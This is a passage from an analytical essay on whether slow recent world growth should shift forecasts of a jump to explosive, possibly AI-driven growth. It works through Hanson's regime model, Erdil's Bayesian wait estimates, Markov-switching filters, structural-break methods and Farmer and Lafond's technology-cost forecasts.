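On this path, output would have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. In Roodman's series it doubled, growing by 3.7% a year. Some of the gap comes from the data, because Hanson used the version of DeLong's series that multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for better products. Over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. The same allowance raises Roodman's figure to 4.4%, still well below the fitted growth rate. It raises the IMF's 3.5% for 2025 to 4.2%, which falls further short.

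A forecaster who turns to Hanson's model because growth has fallen behind the hyperbola therefore meets a similar problem. The four-curve version does better because the economy doubles every 15 years in its industrial regime, or grows 4.7% a year. Finney thought in 2000 that a 15-year doubling time looked more reasonable than 6.3 years.

### Hanson's forecast of the next regime

To forecast the next switch, Hanson assumed that each regime's length and its speed relative to the previous one are drawn anew from the same distributions. Each past regime is then a sample of what could happen next. The forecast dates vary with the fit and the method of counting.

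| Method | Dates if industry lasts as long as an earlier economic regime | Date if it lasts as long as brain growth (16 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-curve fit, doublings of output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred fit, doublings of output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred fit, doublings of the industrial sector after 2020 | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Both economic dates in the second row had passed before Hanson finished the paper. The third row avoids this by starting the count in 2020, but its dates depend on every later doubling taking 6.3 years. If each doubling takes 20 years instead, which is close to the recent rate, the three dates become roughly 2170, 2195 and 2340.

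In the preferred fit, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next regime. This forecast also depends on the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. If industry instead doubles every 20 years, it is only about 45 times as fast as farming, and the three past ratios give a next doubling time of between 4 and 23 weeks. Even that growth rate would be far above the threshold for explosive growth.

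The change could also come with little warning. In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Hanson points out that each past switch took less time than the previous regime's doubling time. By that rule, and with his 15-year doubling time, the next switch would take less than 15 years. In an earlier essay, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson imagined growth of 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043 and 50% in 2044. The 2042 figure would be the first to stand out from normal fluctuations, just two years before growth passed 30%. Ordinary growth in the 2020s is therefore very weak evidence against a switch in the 2040s.

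Hanson's forecasts changed a good deal in a few years. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested a switch within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In the 2004 essay, Hanson expected a switch within about seven more doublings, or 70 years, to a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. Hanson also revised the data. A March 2000 draft listed 5.3 doublings for hunting, but by May the figure was 8.9 because Hanson had replaced some old guesses about prehistoric population.

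Hanson's wording also became more cautious. The May 2000 version concluded that the world economy would "likely" see a dramatic change within a century, while the abstract of the December version, Hanson (2000), says the evidence only weakly suggests one. Cold Takes calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but says there is no very strong reason why growth regimes should follow any particular pattern in timing or speed.

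### What a long wait implies

The industrial regime has now lasted for more doublings than either farming or hunting did. This would make the next regime overdue only if the hazard of a switch rises as a regime gets older. The table compares three kinds of hazard, all with a median wait of ten doublings at the start.

| | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still waiting after n doublings | 0.5^(n/10) | 1 − n/20 | 10/(10 + n) |
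| Chance of a switch in the next doubling, at the start | 6.7% | 5% | 9.1% |
| The same, after 10 doublings | 6.7% | 10% | 4.8% |
| The same, after 15 doublings | 6.7% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Median further wait, after 10 doublings | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Median further wait, after 15 doublings | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |

With a constant hazard, the expected remaining wait is the same however many doublings have passed without a switch. In the rising column, a switch must come within twenty doublings, as in the methodical search of the desk, so each uneventful doubling shortens the expected remaining wait. In the falling column, the distribution of waits has a heavy tail, so the expected remaining wait grows as uneventful doublings accumulate.

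Growth regimes are like the coin of unknown bias, because two completed examples give only a rough idea of the hazard. The forecaster should therefore use a hazard that falls as the wait goes on, even if the true hazard is constant.

### Erdil's calculation

Erdil applied this reasoning to Hanson's figures, using 8.9 doublings for hunting, 7.5 for farming (from the four-curve fit) and about 10 so far for industry. In the version he prefers, the length of each regime follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate r per doubling. He starts from a prior proportional to 1/r, a standard choice for expressing ignorance about a rate. Each completed regime contributes a factor of r × e^(−r × length), and the unfinished one contributes e^(−10r), the chance that it lasted at least this long. Multiplying everything together gives

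1/r × r e^(−8.9r) × r e^(−7.5r) × e^(−10r) = r e^(−26.4r)

This is the posterior for the rate, up to a constant. For any given r, the chance of x more doublings without a switch is e^(−rx). Averaging that over the posterior gives

chance of lasting x more doublings = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The chance of no switch within x more doublings is one half when x is 26.4 × (√2 − 1), so the median wait is 10.9 doublings. For two more doublings, that chance is (26.4/28.4)², or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of a switch. The average wait is 26.4 doublings, much longer than the median, because the rate of switching could be very low.

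His other version uses a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail. Here the logarithm of one plus the number of doublings follows an exponential distribution. The three lengths become ln 9.9, ln 8.5 and ln 11, which add up to 6.83, and the chance of lasting x more doublings is

(6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

This probability reaches one half when the logarithm is 2.83. Then 11 + x is about 186, so the median wait is 175 more doublings. The chance of a switch within two doublings is just under 5%.

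Erdil prefers the exponential version because 175 doublings would multiply output by about 5 × 10^52, which is hard to reconcile with any physical limit. The number of doublings is a logarithm of output, so a heavy tail in doublings becomes an implausibly heavy one in output. This is a good reason to reject the Pareto median, but it shows only that growth must slow or stop at some point. Neither version separates out the possibility that the industrial regime ends in stagnation instead of a faster regime.

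Erdil also gives a simpler estimate of about 7 more doublings. It assumes a known, constant switching rate of 10% per doubling, or roughly one switch in the ten doublings so far, which gives a median wait of ln 2 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 doublings. Using all the data, with two switches in 26.4 doublings, lowers the rate to 7.6% and raises the median to 9.1. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate raises it further, to 10.9.

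### Each uneventful doubling makes a switch less likely

The next table repeats both calculations for different ages of the industrial regime, keeping the two earlier regimes as they are.

| Doublings so far | Exponential: chance of a switch in the next doubling | Exponential: median further wait | Pareto: chance of a switch in the next doubling | Pareto: median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
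| 0 | 11.2% | 6.8 | 25.2% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 8.9 | 4.8% | 73 |
| 10 | 7.2% | 10.9 | 2.5% | 175 |
| 15 | 6.1% | 13.0 | 1.7% | 300 |

In both versions, the hazard of a switch falls and the median wait lengthens as the regime continues. So a switch never becomes overdue, even though industry has already lasted more doublings than either of the two regimes before it.

Separately, slower growth makes each doubling take more calendar time. These figures use the exponential version and start in 2026, with ten doublings completed.

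| Doubling time | Growth a year | Chance of a switch in the next ten years | Chance by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 11.6% | 11% | 52% | 2095 |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 4.9% | 29% | 2190 |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 3.7% | 23% | 2245 |
| 28 years | 2.5% | 2.7% | 17% | 2332 |

In this model, slow growth moves the median date later and makes a sudden jump less likely in any given decade. A forecaster can still give a jump more weight after slow decades, but only by moving probability from gradual acceleration to this model, as in the example with three hypotheses.

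The calculation also shows how much other evidence an early forecast needs. A 14% chance of a switch within two doublings is odds of about 1 to 6, so making two doublings the median would take evidence about six times as likely if the switch were that close as if it were further away. Erdil thought the AI developments of the time were much weaker evidence than this, although he gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a switch came in the next century or so. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that judgement needs to be revisited, but slow world growth cannot provide the evidence required.

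### What could justify a rising hazard

Hanson suggested a mechanism that would make switches more likely as a regime ages. A new kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. For example, farming may have needed a dense enough population of hunters, and industry may have needed enough farmers. In a looser version, the number of chances to discover a new regime is proportional to the size of the economy. Each doubling then provides roughly as many chances as all the regime's earlier doublings combined.

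Erdil's method can also handle this idea, by counting chances for a switch instead of doublings. Output grew 478-fold during the hunting era and 181-fold during the farming era, and has grown about 1,024-fold so far during the industrial era. Subtracting one from each figure, to leave only the growth, gives a total of about 1,680. The next doubling would add another 1,024, so the chance of completing it without a switch is (1,680/2,704)², or 39%. The median wait for a switch is three-quarters of a doubling, or about 15 years at the recent growth rate.

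The same two past regimes therefore give median waits of 0.75, 11 or 175 doublings, depending on which quantity the forecaster assumes is exponentially distributed.

The data barely distinguish between the first two. Hunting and farming lasted for similar numbers of doublings, which is about four times as likely under a rising hazard, where chances grow with output, as under Erdil's exponential version. But the industrial regime has lasted for more doublings than either, which is 2.5 times as likely under the exponential version. Combined, these favour the rising hazard by less than 2 to 1. A revision to guesses about prehistoric population is enough to reverse this result. With the 5.3 doublings for hunting in Hanson's draft of March 2000, the data would favour the exponential version by about 3 to 1.

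Slow growth is no reason to expect a jump sooner, even if the hazard rises with output. The hazard rises as the economy grows, and a slow decade adds less output than a fast one. If output takes 28 years to double instead of 20, the median wait of three-quarters of a doubling grows from 15 years to 21.

Direct evidence about a particular technology is a better reason to raise the hazard. Hanson argued in the 2004 essay that space colonisation and new energy sources could hardly start a faster regime, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy. Labour takes about 70% of world income, so machines that could replace workers would matter far more. When Finney reposted the essay, he cited Hanson's argument elsewhere that the world economy is slow to absorb even a very broadly useful technology such as the computer, so a single invention is unlikely to start a regime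 of very fast growth quickly. Machines that replace workers might be an exception, since they could also install more machines, but evidence for that has to come from the technology and its use.

### A chance of acceleration in every doubling

Christiano makes a looser forecast from the same history. In his exchange with Garfinkel, he described acceleration as somewhat random, on a timescale set roughly by the current growth rate. He would therefore give each doubling of output a significant chance of bringing faster growth, whether past growth came in separate regimes or followed a noisy continuous curve. He added that stagnation is now more likely than this base rate implies, because growth has been slow for decades.

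Christiano's list of doubling times gives a rough base rate for acceleration. Six of the nine steps from one doubling to the next brought a shorter doubling time. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, turns this into a 64% chance of acceleration at the next step. Without the two latest steps, which both brought slower growth, the chance would have been 78%. So the slow decades lower the chance of acceleration, as he says they should.

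But most of the accelerations in this count were much too small to be regime switches. The largest cut the doubling time from 600 years to 200, tripling the growth rate, while going from 3.5% growth to 30% requires more than an eightfold increase. Christiano's base rate is a reason to doubt that growth will stay at 3% for centuries, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a jump to explosive growth in a single doubling.

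To find jumps of that size, a forecaster has to go back to the switches to farming and industry, and two cases are too few to establish a rate. The two also differ in kind, and Christiano is more willing to see farming as a separate regime than industry, so on his reading there may be only one clear case. Garfinkel found it most plausible that growth before modern times was too messy for any simple model, and that people may be very ignorant about what drove it. Christiano replied that if revolutions are unpredictable, that leads back to his own position, that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so soon. Both agree that the historical record does not rule out a jump, and neither can use it to reliably estimate how often jumps occur.

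Davidson calls a similar attitude the "ignorance story". Growth has risen greatly over history, and 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise. Davidson gives more weight to steady growth when forecasting the near future, because the recent data are better, and more weight to acceleration over longer periods.

Davidson's semi-informative priors for AGI work similarly, but they count trials of one technology, such as years of research, instead of doublings of the whole economy. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of success per trial. For example, if the first year of research had a 1 in 300 chance of success and the prior counts as one imagined success, then after 64 failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in 364.

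If each trial is a fixed increase in computing power, a rapid build-up fits more trials into each year, so the chance per year can rise even as the chance per trial falls. This can happen while GWP is growing slowly. In that case, a slow decade for the world economy would have little effect on the median date or the chance of a sudden breakthrough, unless it also slowed investment in AI.

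## Telling a temporary slow spell from a lasting change

In the example with three hypotheses, twenty slow years had a 10% chance under gradual acceleration, on the assumption that random shocks rarely hide an acceleration for that long. How much a slow spell should move a forecast therefore depends on how large these shocks can be, how long they last, and whether the spell is a shock or the start of a different growth regime.

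### The shape of the noise

Suppose a forecaster's accelerating curve predicts 6% growth this year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and growth comes in at 3%. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability density at 3% is e^(−9/2), or about 1/90, of its peak. The result therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 90 towards a rival hypothesis that predicted 3% with the same noise.

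The Student t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The tails get heavier as a number called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With three degrees of freedom, the density x units from the centre is proportional to (1 + x²/3)^(−2), so a three-unit shortfall counts only 16 to 1 against the prediction.

| Shortfall in standard units | Odds against the predicted value, normal | Odds against it, Student t with three degrees of freedom |
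|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 90 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 270,000 to 1 | 87 to 1 |

A forecaster who began with even odds between the accelerating curve and steady 3% growth would end up giving the curve a probability of 1.1% assuming normal noise, or 5.9% assuming Student t noise. The median date moves later in both cases, but by less under the Student t, which has heavier tails.

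Part of this leniency comes from the choice of unit, which has to fit ordinary years as well as slow ones. This Student t has a standard deviation of 1.7 units, so it is wider than the normal as well as heavier-tailed. If the forecaster shrinks it to the same standard deviation as the normal, a shortfall of three standard deviations counts 100 to 1 against the prediction, slightly more than under normal noise. The heavy tails then make the forecaster more lenient only for more extreme surprises, such as five standard deviations, where the odds are about 680 to 1.

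Heavier tails also make a surge more likely, because the distribution is symmetric. The chance of growth more than three units above the curve is 0.13% a year with normal noise and 2.9% with the Student t. So if the curve predicts 6% growth, a forecaster who widens the tails to account for a slow year also makes growth above 9% about twenty times as likely. Explosive growth is still very unlikely, since reaching 30% would take a surprise of 24 units, which has a chance of about 1 in 12,500 a year. With independent shocks, growth would be expected to return to the curve the year after, so one such year would not be a regime switch.

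Some widening is legitimate. Suppose the forecaster had thought the two shapes equally probable before the three-unit shortfall. The shortfall is 5.2 times as likely under the Student t, so by Bayes' rule the probability of that shape rises from 50% to 84%, and the chance of an equally large surge next year rises from 1.5% to 2.4%. But a forecaster who had never considered heavy tails, and adopts them only after growth disappoints, is relaxing the test because the curve failed it.

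### When symmetric tails are justified

There is good evidence for heavy tails in economic data. *Rare Shocks, Great Recessions* (Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald, 2013) estimated a standard model of the US economy on data from 1964 to 2011, once with normal shocks and once with Student t shocks. The data strongly favoured the Student t, with few degrees of freedom for several of the shocks that drive business cycles, even when the sample left out the Great Recession of 2008–09.

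The Student t is symmetric by construction, though, so a better fit than the normal doesn't show that the upper tail is as heavy as the lower one. US growth tends to be more volatile when it is low. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* (Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of −0.40 since 1980 between the average and the standard deviation of monthly growth over rolling 12-month windows. When growth is low and volatile, the risks to future growth lean downward. The paper's model, built on this pattern, gave appropriate warnings of a severe downturn early in the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, although its median forecasts missed by a wide margin.

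With a lopsided distribution, a forecaster can excuse a slow spell without expecting a surge. If the lower half follows the Student t and the upper half follows the normal curve, a three-unit shortfall is still only 16 to 1 evidence against the prediction, but the chance of a three-unit surge stays at about 0.1%. Symmetric tails are justified only if large upward surprises have been about as common as large downward ones, and US business cycles since the war offer little support for that. Roodman's test on the long record found misses in both directions, but they came in runs, which suggests that the shocks last.

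### Shocks that last

If shocks are independent, a long slow spell requires a series of bad ones, but if their effects persist, a single bad shock can hold back progress for many years. In the simplest model of persistence, each year's deviation from the curve is a fraction of last year's deviation plus a new shock.

Suppose growth falls one standard deviation short of the curve every year for twenty years. If the shocks are independent and normal, the odds favor a rival forecast that predicted the lower rate by e^(20/2), or about 22,000 to 1. If 80% of each year's deviation carries over to the next, the twenty years contain only as much information as 3.1 independent ones, and the odds fall to about 5 to 1. The assumption about persistence affects the odds far more here than the shape of the tails does.

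But persistence also means that the slow spell is likely to continue. If growth is 1 percentage point below the curve this year and shocks are independent, the best forecast for next year is back on the curve. With 80% persistence, the best forecast is 0.8 points below it, and the gap takes about three years to halve. The expected further loss adds up to about 4% of output, or a little over a year of growth at 3%. The forecaster therefore keeps the curve but accepts a somewhat later median date.

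The effect on the chance of a surge depends on which period the forecaster considers. The table gives the chance that growth averages at least one unit above the curve over the next ten years.

| Kind of shock | Chance of a ten-year surge |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.08% |
| 80% persistent, present state unknown | 8.7% |
| 80% persistent, growth now one unit below the curve | 1.8% |

Long surges are much more common over history when luck persists, because good luck lasts as well as bad. But in the decade after a slow spell, a surge is less likely than usual, because growth first has to make up the shortfall.

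A shock can leave output permanently lower even after growth returns to normal. The estimates in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) imply that a typical US recession permanently lowers output by 3%. That is about one year of growth, so a forecast that depends on the level of output should move about a year later.

The most persistent shocks never fade. In *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility*, Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2025) modeled US growth with a trend rate that drifts gradually, and with recessions and spells of high volatility that begin and end abruptly. Standard measures of fit supported including all three features. They found that US trend growth has dropped by about 1 percentage point since the early 2000s, and half of that drop came before the Great Recession. The recession and the pandemic raised volatility only temporarily,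 and adding post-pandemic data hardly changed the estimates.

So the recessions don't account for the whole slowdown in the United States. In this model the trend is as likely to rise as to fall from its current level, so the best forecast is that the lost percentage point does not come back. This moves the median date of a growth-based timeline later, by the same arithmetic as resetting the curve to the observed growth rate. The trend can also drift upward, but only gradually, so the finding doesn't make a sudden shift to faster growth more likely.

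### Hamilton's filter

In his 1989 paper, the economist James Hamilton treated recessions as a separate regime that nobody observes directly. Output figures are noisy, so a low reading could come from a recession or from a weak quarter in an expansion. His filter keeps a running probability for each regime and updates it with each new figure. Economists call his model Markov switching because the chance of a switch depends only on the current regime.

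The earlier calculation with three hypotheses assumed that one of them was true throughout. In Hamilton's model the true regime can change, so the filter takes an extra step before applying Bayes' rule. For example, suppose a slow regime averages 3% growth and a fast one 6%, with normal noise of 1.5 percentage points. In either regime, the chance of switching to the other is 2% a year. Last year the forecaster gave a 20% chance that the fast regime had already begun.

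The prediction step allows for a switch since last year. The fast regime could have been running and continued, or it could have just started:

0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 21.2%

The update step then uses this year's growth. If it is 3%, the figure is exactly what the slow regime predicts and two standard deviations below what the fast regime predicts, so its likelihood under the fast regime is e^(−2), or 0.135, of its likelihood under the slow one. Bayes' rule gives

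0.212 × 0.135 ÷ (0.212 × 0.135 + 0.788 × 1) = 3.5%

This result becomes the starting point for the next year. The table follows three slow years and then three fast ones.

| Year | Growth | Chance of the fast regime after the prediction step | After the update step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 21.2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 6% | 2.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 6% | 16.6% | 59.5% |
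| 6 | 6% | 59.1% | 91.4% |

More slow years would not push the probability much below 0.3%, because a switch could have happened in any of them. That floor lets the filter recover quickly if progress speeds up. One fast year is not enough to make the fast regime probable, but three are. Later figures also improve the estimates for earlier years. In year 4, the estimated chance that the fast regime was already running was 15%, but with data through year 6, the estimate for year 4 rises to 81%.

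With real data, the forecaster also has to estimate the average growth rates, the noise and the switching chances, usually by choosing the values that give the observed series the highest likelihood, which the filter also calculates. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, reports that such estimates from US output alone come close to the official record of recessions. By that record, growth averages 4.5% a year in expansions, and an expansion has a 95% chance of continuing for another quarter. Hamilton has published the filter's recession probabilities every quarter since 2005 without revising them, and they have tracked the official dates well.

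The estimates are less stable than this record suggests. Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, fitted Hamilton's 1989 model to revised output figures. The chance that a contraction continues for another quarter fell from 0.76 to 0.21, which cuts its expected length from about four quarters to little more than one. The refitted model missed the recession of the mid-1970s entirely. The revised figures for Hamilton's original period alone gave 0.20, so the longer sample did not cause the drop. If revising modern US statistics can change the estimates this much, switching chances estimated from conjectural figures for ancient economies deserve little trust.

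### Has the fast regime begun, or is it still to come?

Data showing slow progress are strong evidence that the fast regime is not under way now, but much weaker evidence about whether it will start later. In the example, three slow years cut the probability that the fast regime had begun from 20% to 0.4%, while the probability of switching from the slow regime to the fast one stayed at 2% each year.

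The forecaster has to estimate the 2% from past switches. If it came from one switch in fifty slow years, three more slow years would lower it only to 1.9%, a much smaller change than the drop in the other probability.

The two can be combined into a forecast for any later year. The chance that the fast regime will be running in k years is

50% + 0.96^k × (chance now − 50%)

The 50% is the long-run share of time the economy spends in the fast regime, since switches are equally likely in both directions. The 0.96 is the chance of staying in the fast regime (0.98) minus the chance of entering it from the slow one (0.02).

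| The fast regime is running | Seen before the three slow years | Seen after them |
|---|---|---|
| One year later | 21% | 2.4% |
| Ten years later | 30% | 17% |
| Fifty years later | 46% | 44% |

The slow years change next year's forecast a great deal but barely affect the forecast for fifty years ahead. The median start date of the fast regime moves from year 23 to year 37, almost entirely because the slow years rule out a start that had already happened. A forecaster would misread the calculation by reporting the later date as evidence that switches are rare, or by reporting that a switch is now more likely.

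The hazard need not be constant. Hamilton's 2016 survey describes versions in which it depends on other data, and Caldara and colleagues let financial and economic conditions change the odds of entering a bad regime. A forecaster of world growth could let the hazard depend on how much work AI can do, so that it could rise while growth was still slow. But it is hard to estimate how strongly the hazard should respond. Hamilton notes in *Regime-Switching Models* (2005) that data often contain too few switches to estimate such effects accurately, which is why most applications keep the chances of a switch constant. For AI and world growth there has been no such switch, so the forecaster has to assume the size of the effect.

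### Whether old regimes are more likely to end

A regime shows duration dependence if its chance of ending changes with its age. To allow for it, Durland and McCurdy (1994), in *Duration-Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth*, extended Hamilton's filter to keep track of how long the economy has probably been in its current regime. The chance of staying then follows an S-shaped curve in the regime's age:

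chance of staying = e^(b + c × age) ÷ (1 + e^(b + c × age))

Old regimes are more likely to end than young ones if c is negative, and less likely if c is positive. If c is zero, age makes no difference and the model is Hamilton's original.

Durland and McCurdy found that recessions become more likely to end as they age, but found no such effect for expansions. Lam also let the growth rate change with the age of the expansion or recession, and found that expansions become much less likely to end as they age. A new expansion has about a 0.80 chance of surviving another quarter, rising to 0.90 after ten quarters and 0.95 after five years. By these figures, a five-year-old expansion has at most about a one-in-three chance of ending within two years.

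Beaudry and Portier reached the opposite conclusion in *Duration Dependence in US Expansions*. They estimate that the chance of a recession within two years rises from 25–30% when an expansion is five quarters old to around 50–80% when it is 32 quarters old. They suggest that vulnerabilities build up as an expansion ages.

So economists disagree even about the direction of the effect, although they have far more recessions to study than there have been changes of growth regime. In Lam's model, the effect of age was also no longer statistically significant when average growth was assumed to be constant within each regime. This evidence counts against any claim that the industrial regime of world growth is due to end because it is old.

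### Regimes that have never happened before

Hamilton's filter can identify only the regimes included in the model. If growth in year 4 of the example had been 12% instead of 6%, the filter would have assigned a 99.8% probability to the fast regime and predicted growth of about 5.9% for the next year. It would have treated half of the 12% growth as noise. This seriously limits its use in forecasting explosive growth, since no past regime had growth of 30% a year.

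Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, developed a method for this situation. A structural break is a lasting change in the numbers that govern a series, such as its average or its volatility. The method treats the numbers for each regime as a draw from one common distribution, and uses the past regimes to estimate that distribution's centre and spread. To simulate one possible future, it works as follows:

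1. Draw a chance of staying in the current regime, based on how long this regime and earlier ones have lasted.
2. Use that chance to decide whether and when a break occurs before the forecast date.
3. If there is no break, keep the current regime's numbers.
4. If there is a break, draw a centre and spread that are consistent with the past regimes, then draw the new regime's numbers from the resulting distribution. Repeat for any later breaks.

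The forecast is the average of many simulated futures. The method draws each new regime from a continuous distribution instead of choosing from a list, so a new regime can differ from every past one. More of the simulated futures contain a break as the forecast date gets further away. If the chance of a break is 2% a year, the current regime has an 82% chance of lasting ten more years but only a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. A forecast for the end of the century therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's beliefs about future regimes.

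In the 2004 working-paper version, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on US Treasury bill rates. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast the next five years. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three conventional methods that ignore future breaks. The advantage was clearest after 2000, when rates dropped sharply, possibly because of another break. The test shows that allowing for future breaks can help, but one series over one five-year period is too little to tell how much it usually helps.

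They think the method works because it pulls the estimates for a new regime towards the average of past regimes. That is a sensible default for interest rates, which move within a limited range, but a doubtful one for economic growth, which was far slower in the average past regime than it is in the present one.

*Structural Breaks in an Endogenous Growth Model* (Cogley and Jovanovic, 2020) models US productivity and investment costs. It assumes that after a break, the new regime's parameters come from a distribution that depends on the previous regime, and that people have to learn them from experience. A forecaster who saw growth rise to 12% would likewise be unsure at first whether the new regime averaged 8% or 20%. Cogley and Jovanovic add that statistical tests for breaks have low power, so they often miss real ones.

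### Too few breaks to learn from

Hanson's preferred fit has three growth regimes and three speed-ups, if we count the one from brain growth to hunting. A simplified version of the method shows how much we can learn from them. It assumes that the logarithms of the past values are normally distributed, with no prior information about their mean or spread. The forecast for the logarithm of the next value is then a Student t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of past values.

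| What the method draws | Past values | Middle forecast for the next regime | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over the previous regime | 150, 250 and 140 times | 174 times as fast | 60 to 500 times |
| The same, without the switch to hunting | 250 and 140 times | 187 times as fast | 8 to 4,500 times |
| Doubling time | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years | 1,100 years | 12 minutes to 50 billion years |

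The same three regimes can support very different forecasts. If the forecaster draws speed-ups, as the assumption of Cogley and Jovanovic would suggest, the next regime is almost certainly far faster than industry. Drawing doubling times from a common pool, as in the method of Pesaran and colleagues, gives a middle forecast of a return to growth slower than under farming, with only a 21% chance that a new regime grows by more than 30% a year. Leaving out a single speed-up widens the range from a factor of about eight to a factor of more than five hundred.

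A prior opinion about how much regimes differ would narrow these ranges, but the ranges would then depend mostly on that opinion. Even with seven interest-rate regimes, Pesaran and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to this prior. If it allowed too little variation, the estimated regimes bunched together around their average. *A New Structural Break Model with Application to Canadian Inflation Forecasting* (Maheu and Song, 2012) also pools information across regimes, and offers a more flexible model of how long each one lasts. Better modelling cannot make up for having only two or three breaks.

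The list of speed-ups also excludes slowdowns, because Hanson defines each new regime by faster growth. A forecaster who decides that the slowdown since the 1960s was a lasting change might still add it to the list as a fourth switch, to a regime with, say, half the previous growth rate.

| Forecast if another switch happens | Three speed-ups | Three speed-ups and one slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast | 174 times as fast | 40 times as fast |
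| Chance that growth slows | 0.3% | 17% |
| Chance of a speed-up of more than 500 times | 5% | 25% |

The typical next regime is now slower, yet an extreme jump is five times as likely. Widening the tails of the noise after a slow year has the same effect. The slowdown is unlike anything else on the list, so it increases the estimated spread, and a symmetric distribution applies that increase in both directions. But one halving of growth is no evidence about whether a 500-fold speed-up is possible. If the forecaster models slowdowns and speed-ups separately, the chance of a 500-fold jump, given that growth speeds up, stays at 5%.

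## How well such adjustments have forecast technology

World history contains too few changes of growth regime to show which adjustments work. Individual technologies offer many more cases, because forecasters can test which rules would have predicted decades of cost and performance records. These tests show how far a period of slow progress should shift a forecast date, but they give little support for raising the chance of a jump.

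### Replaying forecasts for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast technology costs from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the model predicts normal progress from the worse position, with no catching up. The estimated drift is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last costs in the record.

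For each forecast, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from just five yearly changes, which left as much data as possible for testing. They then compared 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with what happened. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. Future shocks contribute the τ term, and error in the estimated drift contributes the τ²/m term. The table gives the square root of this formula in units of K.

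| Years ahead | Drift from 5 changes | Drift from 16 changes | Drift from 33 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

When the drift is estimated from only five yearly changes, error in that estimate accounts for 80% of the expected squared error of a 20-year forecast. A slope taken from a few recent years is therefore a poor basis for a long forecast, whether progress in those years was slow or fast.

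Forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the following year. They also found that errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record from 4 changes to 16. If rates of improvement had often changed permanently, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some of the technologies did have lasting changes of trend, but these were too small or rare to have this effect.

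### What a slow spell does to the date

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10 logarithmic points a year for 30 years and must fall by another 100 points, a factor of 2.7, to reach some threshold. The median forecast for reaching it is year 40. Over the next five years, progress slows to 5 points a year, so 75 points remain.

| Forecast after the slow spell | Points a year from now on | Median date |
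|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend line | 15, to catch up | year 40 |
| Keep the old drift, starting from the present cost | 10 | year 42.5 |
| Average the whole record | 9.3 | year 43.1 |
| Use the last five years only | 5 | year 50 |

Farmer and Lafond's results favour averaging growth over the whole record, which delays the forecast date by about three years. Most of that delay comes from the shortfall that built up during the slow period. Extrapolating the recent growth rate instead would delay the date by ten years.

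A slow spell hardly changes the chance of a surge in this model. If yearly shocks are 15 points, the size Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels, and don't carry over between years, the chance of gaining 75 points in the next three years falls from 4.9% before the slow spell to 4.1% after it. The model has no separate process for jumps, and they found little evidence of heavy tails in the forecast errors.

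Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they were. They used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Even among the 53 they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. The test also covers only steady exponential improvement, not acceleration. Farmer and Lafond note that computing has improved superexponentially over longer spans, so assuming a constant average rate of improvement may be reasonable only for 50 years or less.

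### Newer tests of the same approach

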